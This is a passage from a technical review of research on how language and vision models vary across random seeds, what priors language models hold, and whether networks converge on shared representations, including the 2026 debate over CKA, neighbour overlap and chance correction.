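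More recent studies train language models of several sizes from different random seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs to five existing Pythia runs, giving ten for each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was stable across seeds except in two runs, both at the largest size. However, agreement between runs on individual multiple-choice answers was only moderate. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, settled at about 0.5. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on about 63%.

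*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* used half of these runs to compare the probabilities that models give to the next word. Early in training, from about step 256 to step 2,000, the models became less alike even as each got better at predicting text, because they began to use context in different ways. They then slowly became more alike again. This happened faster in the larger models, while the smallest ended training about as different from one another as they were at the start.

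Scale also makes it more likely that every run acquires a given skill. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models with random weights. They then trained the models further on news text mixed with 10% exam questions, using 80 seeds for each model size. The runs with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups. Runs in one group scored close to 0% because they never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, while runs in the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. With 1.5 billion parameters, all the runs scored around 25% or higher.

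*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend in the Pythia runs. On a task that required repeating an earlier sequence, some of the smaller models failed, but all ten models with 160 million parameters succeeded, as did all ten with 410 million. They learned the task at different times, when their attention heads, the parts of a transformer that retrieve information from earlier words, began to retrieve it from the right words. Copying these attention patterns into an earlier version of a model recovered most of the skill.

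These tasks have right answers, and the larger models agree because they have all learned them. This doesn't show that larger models would also agree where the training data leave the answer open. Scale also doesn't remove every effect of chance. *The FID Lottery* (2026) trained image generators of four sizes from ten seeds each and scored them on a standard measure of image quality. The typical difference between seeds was roughly 1–2% of the average score at every size, and was larger for the largest model (1.42%) than for the smallest (0.74%).

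The evidence for language models is also narrow, because three of the four studies used the same set of Pythia runs. None of the models had more than 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhao and colleagues point out that training large models from many seeds is prohibitively expensive. Researchers therefore still know little about how differently two runs of a leading model would behave in unfamiliar situations.

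### How to elicit a language model's prior

Researchers can also study a language model's expectations after pretraining. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) adapts a method that psychologists use with people. Suppose a researcher tells GPT-4 that a man is 40 and asks how long he will live, and GPT-4 answers 78. The researcher then draws a random age between 1 and 78, perhaps 23, and asks again in a new prompt with that age. After enough rounds, the answers no longer depend on the first age and can serve as samples from GPT-4's prior over lifespans.

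The method works for a learner that draws its answers by Bayes' rule. Let *h* be a hypothesis, here the lifespan, and *d* the data, here the current age. If the hypotheses in one round follow the prior *p*(*h*), the data drawn from them follow *p*(*d*). The learner then draws a new hypothesis from *p*(*h* | *d*), so the new hypotheses follow

Σ_*d* *p*(*h* | *d*) *p*(*d*) = *p*(*h*).

The prior therefore reproduces itself from one round to the next, and under mild conditions a chain that starts elsewhere will approach it.

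Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each topic. GPT-4's priors on topics such as the strength of causes, the bias of coins and the length of pharaohs' reigns resembled those that earlier studies had found in people. For causes and coins, they compared the priors by eye because the human data were available only as published charts.

For causes that produce an effect, the elicited prior predicted GPT-4's judgements in new causal problems slightly better than a uniform prior did, with a typical error of 0.19 against 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. For causes that prevent an effect, its typical error was slightly larger, at 0.27 against 0.26, although its predictions correlated better with GPT-4's judgements.

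The coin result is harder to interpret. In each round, GPT-4 estimated a coin's chance of heads from ten flips, and that estimate set the chance of heads for the next ten. Most chains ended near 0% or 100% heads, as they do with people. GPT-4's prior may favor extremely biased coins. But a learner with almost no prior, which just repeated the share of heads it had seen, would produce a similar pattern, because its estimate would stop changing once all ten flips landed the same way.

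### A bias towards heads

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) measured expectations about coins more directly in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They gave models 50 variants of prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" as the next word. All the models leaned towards heads, including versions of Gemma, Phi, Llama, Mistral and OLMoE, which come from five developers.

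Models without post-training gave heads a probability of roughly 60–80% even when the prompt described a coin with a quite different bias. Instruction-tuned models matched the stated bias somewhat better, especially when the prompt said that the coin always or never landed heads. The prior did not change substantially across Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

Example flips worked better than descriptions of the coin. Three flips in the prompt brought the models' probabilities much closer to the coin's true bias, though some gap remained even after 100 flips. Larger Pythia models were no better at learning from the flips, and the 12-billion-parameter model was mostly worse than the smaller ones.

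The models' updates resembled Bayes' rule, except that older flips gradually lost influence. The usual update of a Beta prior adds each flip to the counts of heads and tails. Gupta and colleagues got a better fit to the models by multiplying both counts by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, before adding each new flip.

This kind of forgetting removes the initial prior quickly. If γ is 0.9, the starting counts keep only 0.5% of their weight after 50 flips. But it prevents the lasting agreement that the merging theorem guarantees for learners that never forget. Suppose two models both estimate a 50% chance of heads after a long series of flips, and the next ten flips all come up heads. The estimate rises to 83% in a model with a γ of 0.9, but only to 55% in one with a γ of 0.99. The two models will disagree again after every such streak, however many flips came before it.

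### Shared prior or shared corpus?

The models' common bias towards heads probably comes from their training text. Gupta and colleagues note that some models' vocabularies have no single unit for "tails" and must build it from two, because the word was too rare in their data. A language model learns the prior it brings to a prompt from a huge corpus, and this training may have erased differences between the networks' initial biases. Agreement between two models would then be evidence about the corpus rather than about those initial biases.

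Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, show how such a prior can distort answers. In one test, Llama 3 had to decode a word whose letters had each been shifted one place along the alphabet. It worked out the letters of "infidel" correctly, one by one, but then wrote "infield", a more probable word. When it counted letters, it mostly answered with multiples of ten. Adding "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt improved its accuracy on some tasks. Further training of selected layers helped more consistently, even on answers absent from that training. Developers can therefore weaken a prior that came from the corpus, so two models with the same pretraining data may still give different answers.

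Earlier learning can also outweigh differences in design. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared four types of network on simple concepts, which classify objects by features such as colour and shape. With random initial weights and five examples per concept, accuracy ranged from 64% to 73%, depending on the type of network and the format of the data. The researchers then used meta-learning, which trains a network on many related tasks to find initial weights from which it can learn a new one quickly. This raised accuracy and narrowed the range to 82–86%. But all four types generalised poorly to tasks far from their earlier training.

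In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) changed one ingredient of language model training at a time and examined over 6,000 saved versions of models. They plotted each model's prediction error on general text against its error on test questions. Changing the pretraining data shifted this curve substantially. Replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which has a very different design, hardly moved it. The researchers suggest that common designs may have very similar inductive biases. But the curves show only average errors, so Llama and Mamba could still disagree on many individual questions, as the Pythia runs did despite similar average accuracy.

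## Do networks represent the world more alike as they grow?

Most of the current debate about whether networks represent the world alike goes back to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues. It holds that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different data and for different purposes, and even when one learns from images and another from text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the hypothesis, images and text are the shadows, and a network that learns from enough of either is supposed to recover the structure of the world behind both.

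### Kernels and shared neighbours

Researchers can't compare two networks' vectors number by number, because each network has its own coordinates and often its own vector length. They can compare which inputs each network treats as similar. A kernel records this. If a network encodes an input *a* as the vector *f*(*a*), its kernel is

*K*(*a*, *b*) = *f*(*a*) · *f*(*b*),

where the dot stands for the inner product: multiply the vectors number by number and add up the results. If a network encodes a dog as (3, 1) and a wolf as (2, 2), the kernel's value for the pair is 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8. Rotating the whole space changes the vectors but not the kernel.

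Huh and colleagues compare kernels by mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input, they list the *k* other inputs that each network places nearest to it, then compute the fraction of neighbours that the two lists share. The score is the average of this fraction over all inputs.

Suppose two networks encode five pictures as vectors of length 1 in a plane, so that each vector is simply a direction. The kernel's value for two pictures is then the cosine of the angle between them, and a smaller angle means a closer neighbour. With *k* = 2, the lists look like this:

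| Picture | Direction in A | Nearest two in A | Direction in B | Nearest two in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 0° | dog, cat | 0° | dog, cat | 2 |
| Dog | 10° | wolf, cat | 40° | cat, car | 1 |
| Cat | 25° | dog, wolf | 50° | dog, car | 1 |
| Car | 80° | bus, cat | 70° | bus, cat | 2 |
| Bus | 95° | car, cat | 90° | car, cat | 2 |

The networks share 8 of 10 neighbours, an overlap of 0.8. With only five pictures, random neighbour lists would overlap by 0.5 on average, so real tests use far more inputs.

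### Better vision models are more alike

In their first experiment, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, with *k* = 10. They rated each model on 19 image classification tasks by training a linear classifier on top of its representation. A model counted as solving a task if it reached at least 80% of the best score among the 78. Models that solved many tasks had similar representations, while those of weaker models varied more.

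The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of competence, because many of the 78 models had learned from synthetic images of various kinds. The differences in training images alone might make such models do badly on photographs and differ from one another.

An older method, model stitching, tests whether one network can use another's representation. A researcher runs an input through the first layers of one network, converts the result with a small trained layer, and feeds it into the later layers of a second network. Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which Lenc and Vedaldi connected a network trained on pictures of objects with one trained on pictures of places, and the hybrid still performed well. Early layers were easier to exchange than later ones. Moschella and colleagues later joined an encoder for English text to a decoder for French without training a connecting layer. A trained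 connecting layer can stretch and skew the space, though, so a successful stitch that uses one doesn't show that each input had the same nearest neighbours in both networks.

### Language models and vision models

The second experiment compared networks that take different kinds of input. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images from Wikipedia, each paired with its caption. The vision model received the images and the language model the captions, so each had its own kernel. They compared the layers of one model with those of the other and kept the highest score.

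Language models that predicted web text better had neighbours that overlapped more with those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Stronger vision models also overlapped more with language models. CLIP, a vision model that learned from captioned images, overlapped more than models trained on images alone, but its overlap fell after further training on image classification.

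The highest overlap was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01 for any one pair of layers, so the networks have something in common. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that the size of the trend also depends on the score used.

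### Translation without paired examples

If two networks arrange their inputs alike, it should be possible to match their spaces without knowing which vectors belong to the same input, much as someone could line up two unlabeled maps of the same country. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conjecture in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* that this is possible for networks with the same training objective and the same kind of input. They call this the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

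The vec2vec method starts with a million vectors from each of two text encoders, which have processed different passages. A translator network learns to map both sets into a shared space and from there into either encoder's own space. Other networks learn to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, while the translator learns to produce vectors they can't distinguish. Training also penalizes the translator if translating a vector into the other encoder's space and back doesn't recover the original, or if translation changes how similar the vectors are to one another.

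Jha and colleagues then checked whether a translated vector landed closest to the second encoder's vector for the same text, out of 8,192 candidates. It did for 82–100% of texts when the encoders were built on different base models. On medical records, which are very unlike the Wikipedia-based training passages, it did for 1–60%. Training was unstable, so they kept the best of several attempts for each pair of encoders.

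Three of the encoders were built on the same base model, BERT, and matched each other for at least 99% of texts without any translation, probably because of their common origin. The results for encoders with different base models are better evidence of convergence, although those encoders were also all transformers trained on text.

Translating between images and text is harder. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) found that vec2vec did little better than chance at it. The paper's own method first sorts each network's vectors into 30 clusters and pairs the clusters across networks so that the similarities among them agree as closely as possible. It then alternates between guessing which image goes with which caption and finding the rotation that best fits those guesses. On average, 15.4% of captions ranked above an image's true caption, compared with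 50% for chance and 0.06% for a version of CLIP trained on 400 million captioned images. The matches usually got the type of scene right but missed the details.

*From Pairwise to Collective* (Yin, Mao and colleagues, 2026) improved on this by merging seven vision encoders into one space and three text encoders into another, then matching the two spaces. Matching the encoders one pair at a time failed in 68 of 105 attempts, while the merged spaces gave a usable match for every pair. The average error fell from 0.146 to 0.010. The merged spaces were more alike than any single pair of vision and text encoders, perhaps because merging averages out each network's peculiarities and leaves what the networks share.

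Both studies mostly used captions that people wrote to describe pictures. Schnaus and colleagues point out that much of the text on the web doesn't describe anything visible, so it may share less structure with images.

### Molecules and brains

Scientific models offer another test, because they can receive different descriptions of the same physical objects. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take a molecule as input in the form of a string of letters, others as the positions of its atoms in space. The more accurately a model predicted the energy of materials, the more its representation resembled that of the best model.

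When models trained mainly on materials were given unfamiliar molecules, nearly all of them fell back on a similar representation that contained little information. By measures of overall similarity, they were more alike on these molecules than on familiar materials. Networks can therefore resemble each other because they all leave out the same information. Training data also mattered more than design. A model trained on small molecules differed sharply from one of nearly the same design trained on materials.

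Human brains differ from neural networks in hardware and learning method, although language models learn from text that people wrote. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that compared language models with brain scans. Several found that larger models predicted brain activity better. But larger models also use longer vectors, which can make prediction easier even if a model has learned nothing. When Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. López-Cardona and colleagues still conclude that the evidence as a whole supports convergence, though they find that neither size nor skill at predicting words fully explains it.

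### Three proposed causes

Huh and colleagues propose three reasons why networks would converge. The first is that every additional task rules out some representations. A network that only has to tell cats from cars can succeed by detecting wheels. If it must also recognise breeds and judge distances, far fewer representations will work. Predicting text from the whole web involves a huge number of tasks, so it should leave few suitable representations.

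This argument is stronger for what information networks represent than for how they arrange it. Braun and colleagues showed that two networks can solve the same task but arrange their inputs differently.

The second proposed cause is capacity. Suppose a training objective has one best representation. Two small networks may be unable to reach it and settle on different approximations, while two large networks can both come close. If the networks have different objectives, greater capacity makes them more alike only if those objectives have similar best solutions. Training must also be able to find these solutions.

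Greater capacity could also make networks less alike, because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. Huh and colleagues therefore add a third cause of convergence, neural networks' bias toward simple functions, which they expect to strengthen as networks grow. This bias narrows the options, but Mingard and colleagues found that it still allows many different functions. The experiments with vision and language models didn't vary the three causes separately, so they don't show how much each one contributes.

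### A common endpoint in an idealised world

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but notes that researchers disagree about what the networks are converging to. Huh and colleagues propose one answer, which they derive for a simplified world.

This world is a sequence of separate events. Each event has exactly one picture and one caption, and neither loses any information about it. A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations, some from nearby moments and some drawn independently, and learns to tell the two kinds of pair apart. It scores each pair by the inner product of the two vectors. If the world is smooth enough for inner products to express the best possible scores, the ideal learner's kernel equals the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two observations, plus a constant:

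PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [ *P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*)) ].

Here *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that *a* and *b* occur close together. Suppose lightning and thunder each have a probability of 0.1. If they were unrelated, they would occur together with a probability of 0.01. If the actual probability is 0.04, the ratio is 4, and the PMI is the logarithm of 4, which is 2 in base 2.

Every event has one picture and one caption, so pictures of lightning and thunder occur together exactly as often as their captions do. A learner trained only on pictures therefore learns the same kernel, up to a constant, as one trained only on captions.

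Huh and colleagues tested this idea on colours. They counted how often pairs of colours occurred within four pixels of each other in small photographs. They then arranged the colours in space using pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two colours occur together than they would by chance. They also arranged 20 colour words by the distances between a language model's vectors for sentences about them. Both layouts resembled one based on how people perceive colours.

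Real pictures and captions lose information, so the proof doesn't apply to them exactly. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that words may not convey the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and that no picture easily expresses "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which two networks converge only to the extent that their inputs share information. In a first test, they had a language model shorten detailed image descriptions to different lengths. Longer descriptions produced more overlap between the representations of language and vision models.

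They also limit the hypothesis to systems that do many tasks well, because a program that predicts protein shapes and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common. They had not yet seen the same degree of convergence in robotics.

### Does the training task set the endpoint?

*Contextures* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an endpoint that depends on what developers train networks to do. In its theory, a network learns from the association between an input *X* and a context *A*. If the input is a photograph, the context might be its label or caption. If the input is a sentence, the context might be a copy with some words missing.

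The association defines an operator *T*, which turns any function *g* of the context into a function of the input:

(*Tg*)(*x*) = E[*g*(*A*) | *x*].

This is the average of *g* over the contexts that go with *x*. For example, if *g* is 1 for captions that mention snow and 0 for all others, then (*Tg*)(*x*) is the probability that the caption of photograph *x* mentions snow. The operator's top singular functions are the features of the input most strongly associated with the context. A representation of *d* numbers keeps the most information about the context if it captures the top *d* of these features, and Zhai and colleagues proved that many common training methods push representations toward this. Larger networks can approximate the features more closely, so networks of different designs should approach the same ones.

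They checked this on a small dataset about abalone, a type of sea snail, for which they could compute the features exactly. The correlation between a trained network's representation and these features reached 0.9, and the neighbour overlap exceeded 0.8. But beyond a certain width or depth, the representations of larger networks were no closer to these features and were sometimes further away, possibly because larger networks were harder to train.

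The theory predicts which features a network can build from weighted sums of its internal numbers, but not how close together the network places different inputs. Under the theory, weather models A and B, described earlier, have learned the same thing even though their nearest neighbours differ. Zhai and colleagues had to put the vectors into a standard form before measuring neighbour overlap. Their theory therefore explains shared information better than it explains the shared neighbours that Huh and colleagues found.

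Networks may also become alike because people design the contexts, and developers choose similar training tasks. *Contextures* (Zhai, 2025) suggests that vision and language models resemble each other because the usual contexts for images and text have similar top features. A sufficiently strange context, such as one made by randomly shuffling an image's pixels, would lead to a different representation, and a larger network would only approximate that representation more closely.

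## How much of the measured similarity survives better measurement?

A similarity score means little without knowing what unrelated networks would score and whether that chance score rises as networks grow. In 2026, four studies re-examined Huh and colleagues' evidence and reached different conclusions, although all four used the same 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions and many of the same models.

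### Why bigger networks get higher scores

Neighbour overlap is a local measure, because it depends only on which inputs lie closest to each other. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a very common global measure, uses every pair of inputs. It starts from each network's kernel, the table of inner products between inputs, after shifting the vectors so that their average is zero. If *A* and *B* are the two tables, then

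CKA = Σ *A_ij* *B_ij* / √(Σ *A_ij*² × Σ *B_ij*²).

The CKA score is 1 if the tables are the same up to a constant factor. Suppose network A places three pictures at −1, 0 and 1 on a line, and network B places them at −1, −1 and 2. The products of matching table entries add up to 9. The squared entries add up to 4 for A and 36 for B, and the square root of 4 × 36 is 12, so the CKA is 9/12, or 0.75.

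Gröger and colleagues showed that CKA rises with a network's width *d*, the number of dimensions in its vectors, even if two networks have nothing in common. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random vectors are almost perpendicular, so the inner product of two different inputs is small compared with that of an input with itself. Both kernels then have large values only on the diagonal, so they look alike whatever the networks have learned. With *n* inputs, the chance score is of order *d*/*n*. In the comparisons of vision and language models, *d*/*n* ranged from 0.19 to 8. When Gröger and colleagues added dimensions to random vectors, CKA approached 0.8. The chance level of neighbour overlap is *k*/(*n* − 1), which doesn't depend on width.

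Depth also inflates scores. Researchers usually don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons, and two 48-layer networks allow 2,304. The more comparisons there are, the higher the top score tends to be by chance. This effect grows slowly, at most with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, but deeper networks tend to be wider too, so the inflation from depth adds to the inflation from width.

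### Shuffling the captions

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images. They recomputed the score in exactly the same way, including the search for the best pair of layers, and repeated this hundreds of times. This gives a threshold τ that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time. A raw score *s* above the threshold becomes

(*s* − τ) / (1 − τ),

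and anything below it becomes zero. For example, a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. Researchers call this calibrating the score, which has nothing to do with the calibration of probabilities.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the language model's capability.

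| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA, version with a chance level of zero | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (how well one set of vectors rotates onto the other) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

All 204 pairs were still more similar than expected by chance on both global and local measures, but global similarity no longer grew much with capability. A variant of CKA that gives most weight to nearby inputs showed no agreement after correction, so the models matched on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge only on shared neighbourhoods. Models of video and text showed the same pattern.

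This weakens the original evidence less than it may seem to, because Huh and colleagues had relied mainly on neighbour overlap, which survived, and had seen only a weak trend with CKA.

### Can the correction remove a real trend?

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction can itself hide a real increase in global similarity. They use an exact formula for the chance level of CKA between two layers:

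√(*e_A* × *e_B*) / (*n* − 1).

Here *e* is a layer's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions over which its vectors spread. With 1,024 inputs, the chance level is 0.10 for two layers with an effective dimension of 100, and 0.39 for two layers with an effective dimension of 400. When the captions are shuffled, the highest score tends to come from the pair of layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair that matches best when the captions are correct.

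Suppose the best score rises from 0.40 for a small model to 0.50 for a large one, and the threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.40 because one layer of the large model spreads its vectors more widely. The corrected score then falls from 0.25 to 0.17, even if the best-matching layers have become more alike.

Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. The table shows how CKA trends with model size, from 1 (the score always rises with size) to −1 (it always falls).

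| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they compared fixed layers from the middle or end of the networks, correcting for chance did not change the direction of the trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

Their evidence doesn't establish global convergence either. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA trends rest on three model sizes each, too few for statistical significance. Contrary to their prediction, correcting each pair of layers before picking the highest score also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, so the order of the two steps doesn't fully explain the result. The studies also disagree about how correction affects the version of CKA with a chance level of zero. Gröger and colleagues found that the trend in this measure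 vanished when they corrected it across all models together, but Shi and colleagues found that correction changed the trend by at most 0.06 within any family.

Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values in the vectors before comparing them, a choice that can affect both local and global measures. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ models, neighbour overlap rose with size when values were clipped (a trend of 0.84) but fell when they were not (−0.92). The trend of CKA changed from 0.70 with clipping to −1.00 without it. Even the growth of neighbour overlap can therefore depend on clipping, at least in this family.

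### From a thousand images to fifteen million

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) questioned what neighbour overlap measures. In a set of only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbours of a picture of a car may be pictures of any vehicles, because the set contains nothing closer. In a much larger collection, the nearest neighbour may be a car photographed in the same pose for a vision model, and a caption about the same model of car in a different pose for a language model. The two models then no longer agree, even though each neighbour is a closer match than before.

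Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 images as queries and searched for their neighbours in ever larger collections, after removing near-duplicates. The table shows the overlap between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA.

| Neighbours compared | 1,024 images | 15 million images |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| Nearest 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

An overlap of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times what chance would give with so many images. But as Koepke and colleagues point out, identical representations would give the same neighbours however large the collection. Two networks that take the same kind of input came much closer to full agreement. In collections of up to a million items, two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes gave the same nearest neighbour 59–62% of the time, and two DINOv2 models did so 35–45% of the time. The test getting harder for every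 pair of networks therefore doesn't fully explain the fall. Poor captions don't explain it either, because new descriptions of around 500 words per image raised the overlap but didn't stop it from falling as the collection grew.

The overlap did stay stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, always covering the nearest 1%. The original test used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1%, and Koepke and colleagues conclude that it measured agreement on broad categories. They think the "local" neighbourhoods that survived the correction in the work on the Aristotelian hypothesis reflect the same coarse structure as the global measures, because those neighbourhoods also covered 1% of the images.

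Shi and colleagues reply that the collapse comes at least partly from holding *k* fixed. In a larger collection, the tenth-nearest neighbour lies closer to the query, so the same *k* is a stricter test. They measured the overlap at *k* = 10 on sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs. Each doubling of the set reduced it by about a third for a typical pairing of a vision model with a language model, by about 14% for two vision models, and by less than 1% for two Pythia models trained from different random seeds.

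The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since Koepke and colleagues also treat a fixed *k* in a larger collection as a finer test. Shi and colleagues' reply shows that the lower agreement in the larger collection does not mean the agreement in the small one was an accident. But their measurements also confirm that vision and language models lose agreement at close range much faster than two models of the same kind do.

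### Do stronger language models still move closer to vision?

The trend with capability also depends on the size of the collection. In Koepke and colleagues' comparison among a million images, stronger language models no longer shared more of their ten nearest neighbours with the vision model, but they did share more of their nearest 1%.

They also repeated the original test on 1,024 images with 55 language models, including many newer ones. To see whether the old trend continued, they used a line fitted to the older models to predict the overlap of the newer ones. On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the line did worse than guessing the newer models' average. The overlap levelled off, including among models without post-training. On two measures closer to ordinary language prediction, the line still explained 30% and 49% of the variation.

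The overlap may have levelled off because each comparison used a fixed vision model, which could limit how closely any language model can align with it. The same levelling off appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Newer vision models might still align more closely with newer language models.

### What richer captions can and can't fix

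Koepke and colleagues then examined what the models share using ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into classes such as dog breeds. Besides CKA, they used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which ranks all pairs of inputs by distance in each network and correlates the two rankings. They used the agreement between two vision models as a reference for interpreting the scores.

Vision and language models reached 83–92% of that level by CKA, but only 51–58% by RSA. CKA gives most weight to the few directions along which the inputs vary most, whereas RSA uses the whole ranking of pairwise similarities. Longer captions helped only up to around 100–250 words. Different language models agreed closely about the same captions, so the captions did contain fine distinctions, but the language models arranged them differently from the vision models.

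Vision and language models share some fine structure as well as broad categories. Within single classes, RSA between vision and language models reached 77–85% of the level between two vision models, a smaller relative gap than for the ranking as a whole.

### Which inputs are related, and how far apart?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection to the contrast between local and global similarity. Neighbour overlap depends only on which inputs are close, whereas CKA also depends on how close they are. Switching from one measure to the other therefore changes both the scale of the comparison, from local to global, and whether exact distances matter.

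To separate them, You et al. needed a global measure that ignores exact distances, so they compared the networks' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects all inputs with the smallest total length, like the shortest road network joining every town in a country. The score is the share of the *n* − 1 links that two networks' trees have in common, where *n* is the number of inputs. After the shuffling correction, this score generally rose with model size, as neighbour overlap did, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the same 204 pairs of models. You et al. conclude that networks converge on which inputs are related, globally as well as locally.

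They then added distances. After putting both networks on a common scale, they gave each shared link a weight of

exp( −|log *D_A* − log *D_B*| / τ ),

where *D_A* and *D_B* are its lengths in the two networks and τ, here a tolerance, sets how much disagreement the test allows.

| Tolerance τ | Weight of a link that is 10% longer in one network | Neighbour score kept | Tree score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
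| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | below 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A smaller tolerance can only lower the weights, so the fall is unsurprising. More importantly, similarity also grew less with model size as the tolerance tightened. The networks became more alike with size in which inputs they relate, but the exact distances between inputs converged much less.

Shi and colleagues accept the measurements but doubt that the trees reveal much global structure. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of any tree. In Shi and colleagues' data, these links made up about 85% of each tree and about 88% of the links that two trees shared. The tree score therefore mostly measures neighbour overlap with *k* = 1, so its high correlation with neighbour overlap is weak evidence of global structure. The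 remaining links, which join separate clusters of neighbours, matched more often than chance in at least 93% of pairs. This suggests some shared global structure, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that it grows with model size.

Distances could also differ harmlessly if one network stretches large distances more than another but keeps all distances in the same order. Shi and colleagues proved that two common training objectives lead to this difference in an idealised model. But in real vision and language models, allowing for any such stretching removed only about 0.1% of the mismatch beyond what a straight-line fit removed. Networks trained on small images with the two objectives didn't follow the theorem either, and differed even in which images were neighbours.

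### Strong and weak tests

Shi and colleagues trace much of the dispute to the strength of the tests. One test is stronger than another if passing the first guarantees passing the second. Networks with the same distances must also rank them in the same order, and networks with the same ranking must have the same nearest neighbours, but the reverse doesn't hold. The ideal learners in Huh and colleagues' proof agree on all distances, which is the strongest of these tests, but the main experimental evidence comes from neighbour overlap, one of the weakest.

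A flexible similarity measure can give high scores to networks that a stricter one would easily distinguish. *Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 vision models from six families and tested how well different measures tell the families apart. Some measures first fit a transformation from one network's vectors to the other's, and the more flexible ones allow a wider range of transformations. A measure that allowed any linear transformation separated the families by 2.0 standard deviations on average, one that allowed only rotations and reflections by 3.0, and one that matched individual units by 3.6. RSA, which fits no transformation, did best at 4.0.

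### Same behaviour, different insides

The weather models described earlier made identical forecasts from different representations, and real networks can differ in the same way. Koepke and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley, *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, which compares small networks that each draw a single picture. Some networks evolved as people repeatedly chose the pictures they found interesting, while others learned to draw the same pictures by standard training. The evolved networks tended to handle each feature of a picture in one place, whereas the trained networks split single features across unrelated neurons and mixed unrelated features together.

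Kumar and colleagues call this disorder a fractured entangled representation. They hypothesise that it also occurs in large models and may harm those models' ability to generalise and keep learning. This remains speculative at that scale, because a network that draws one picture is very different from a language model. Smith, Mannering and Marcu showed in 2025 that model stitching can also succeed between networks whose representations differ.

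### Does shared structure mean shared reality?

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) argues that even if two networks had identical kernels, this would not show that they represent reality. The argument draws on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A pattern of brain activity might usually occur when someone sees a dog, but sometimes also when they see a horse in poor light. Correlation alone can't settle whether the pattern means "dog", with occasional mistakes, or "dog or badly lit horse", with no mistakes.

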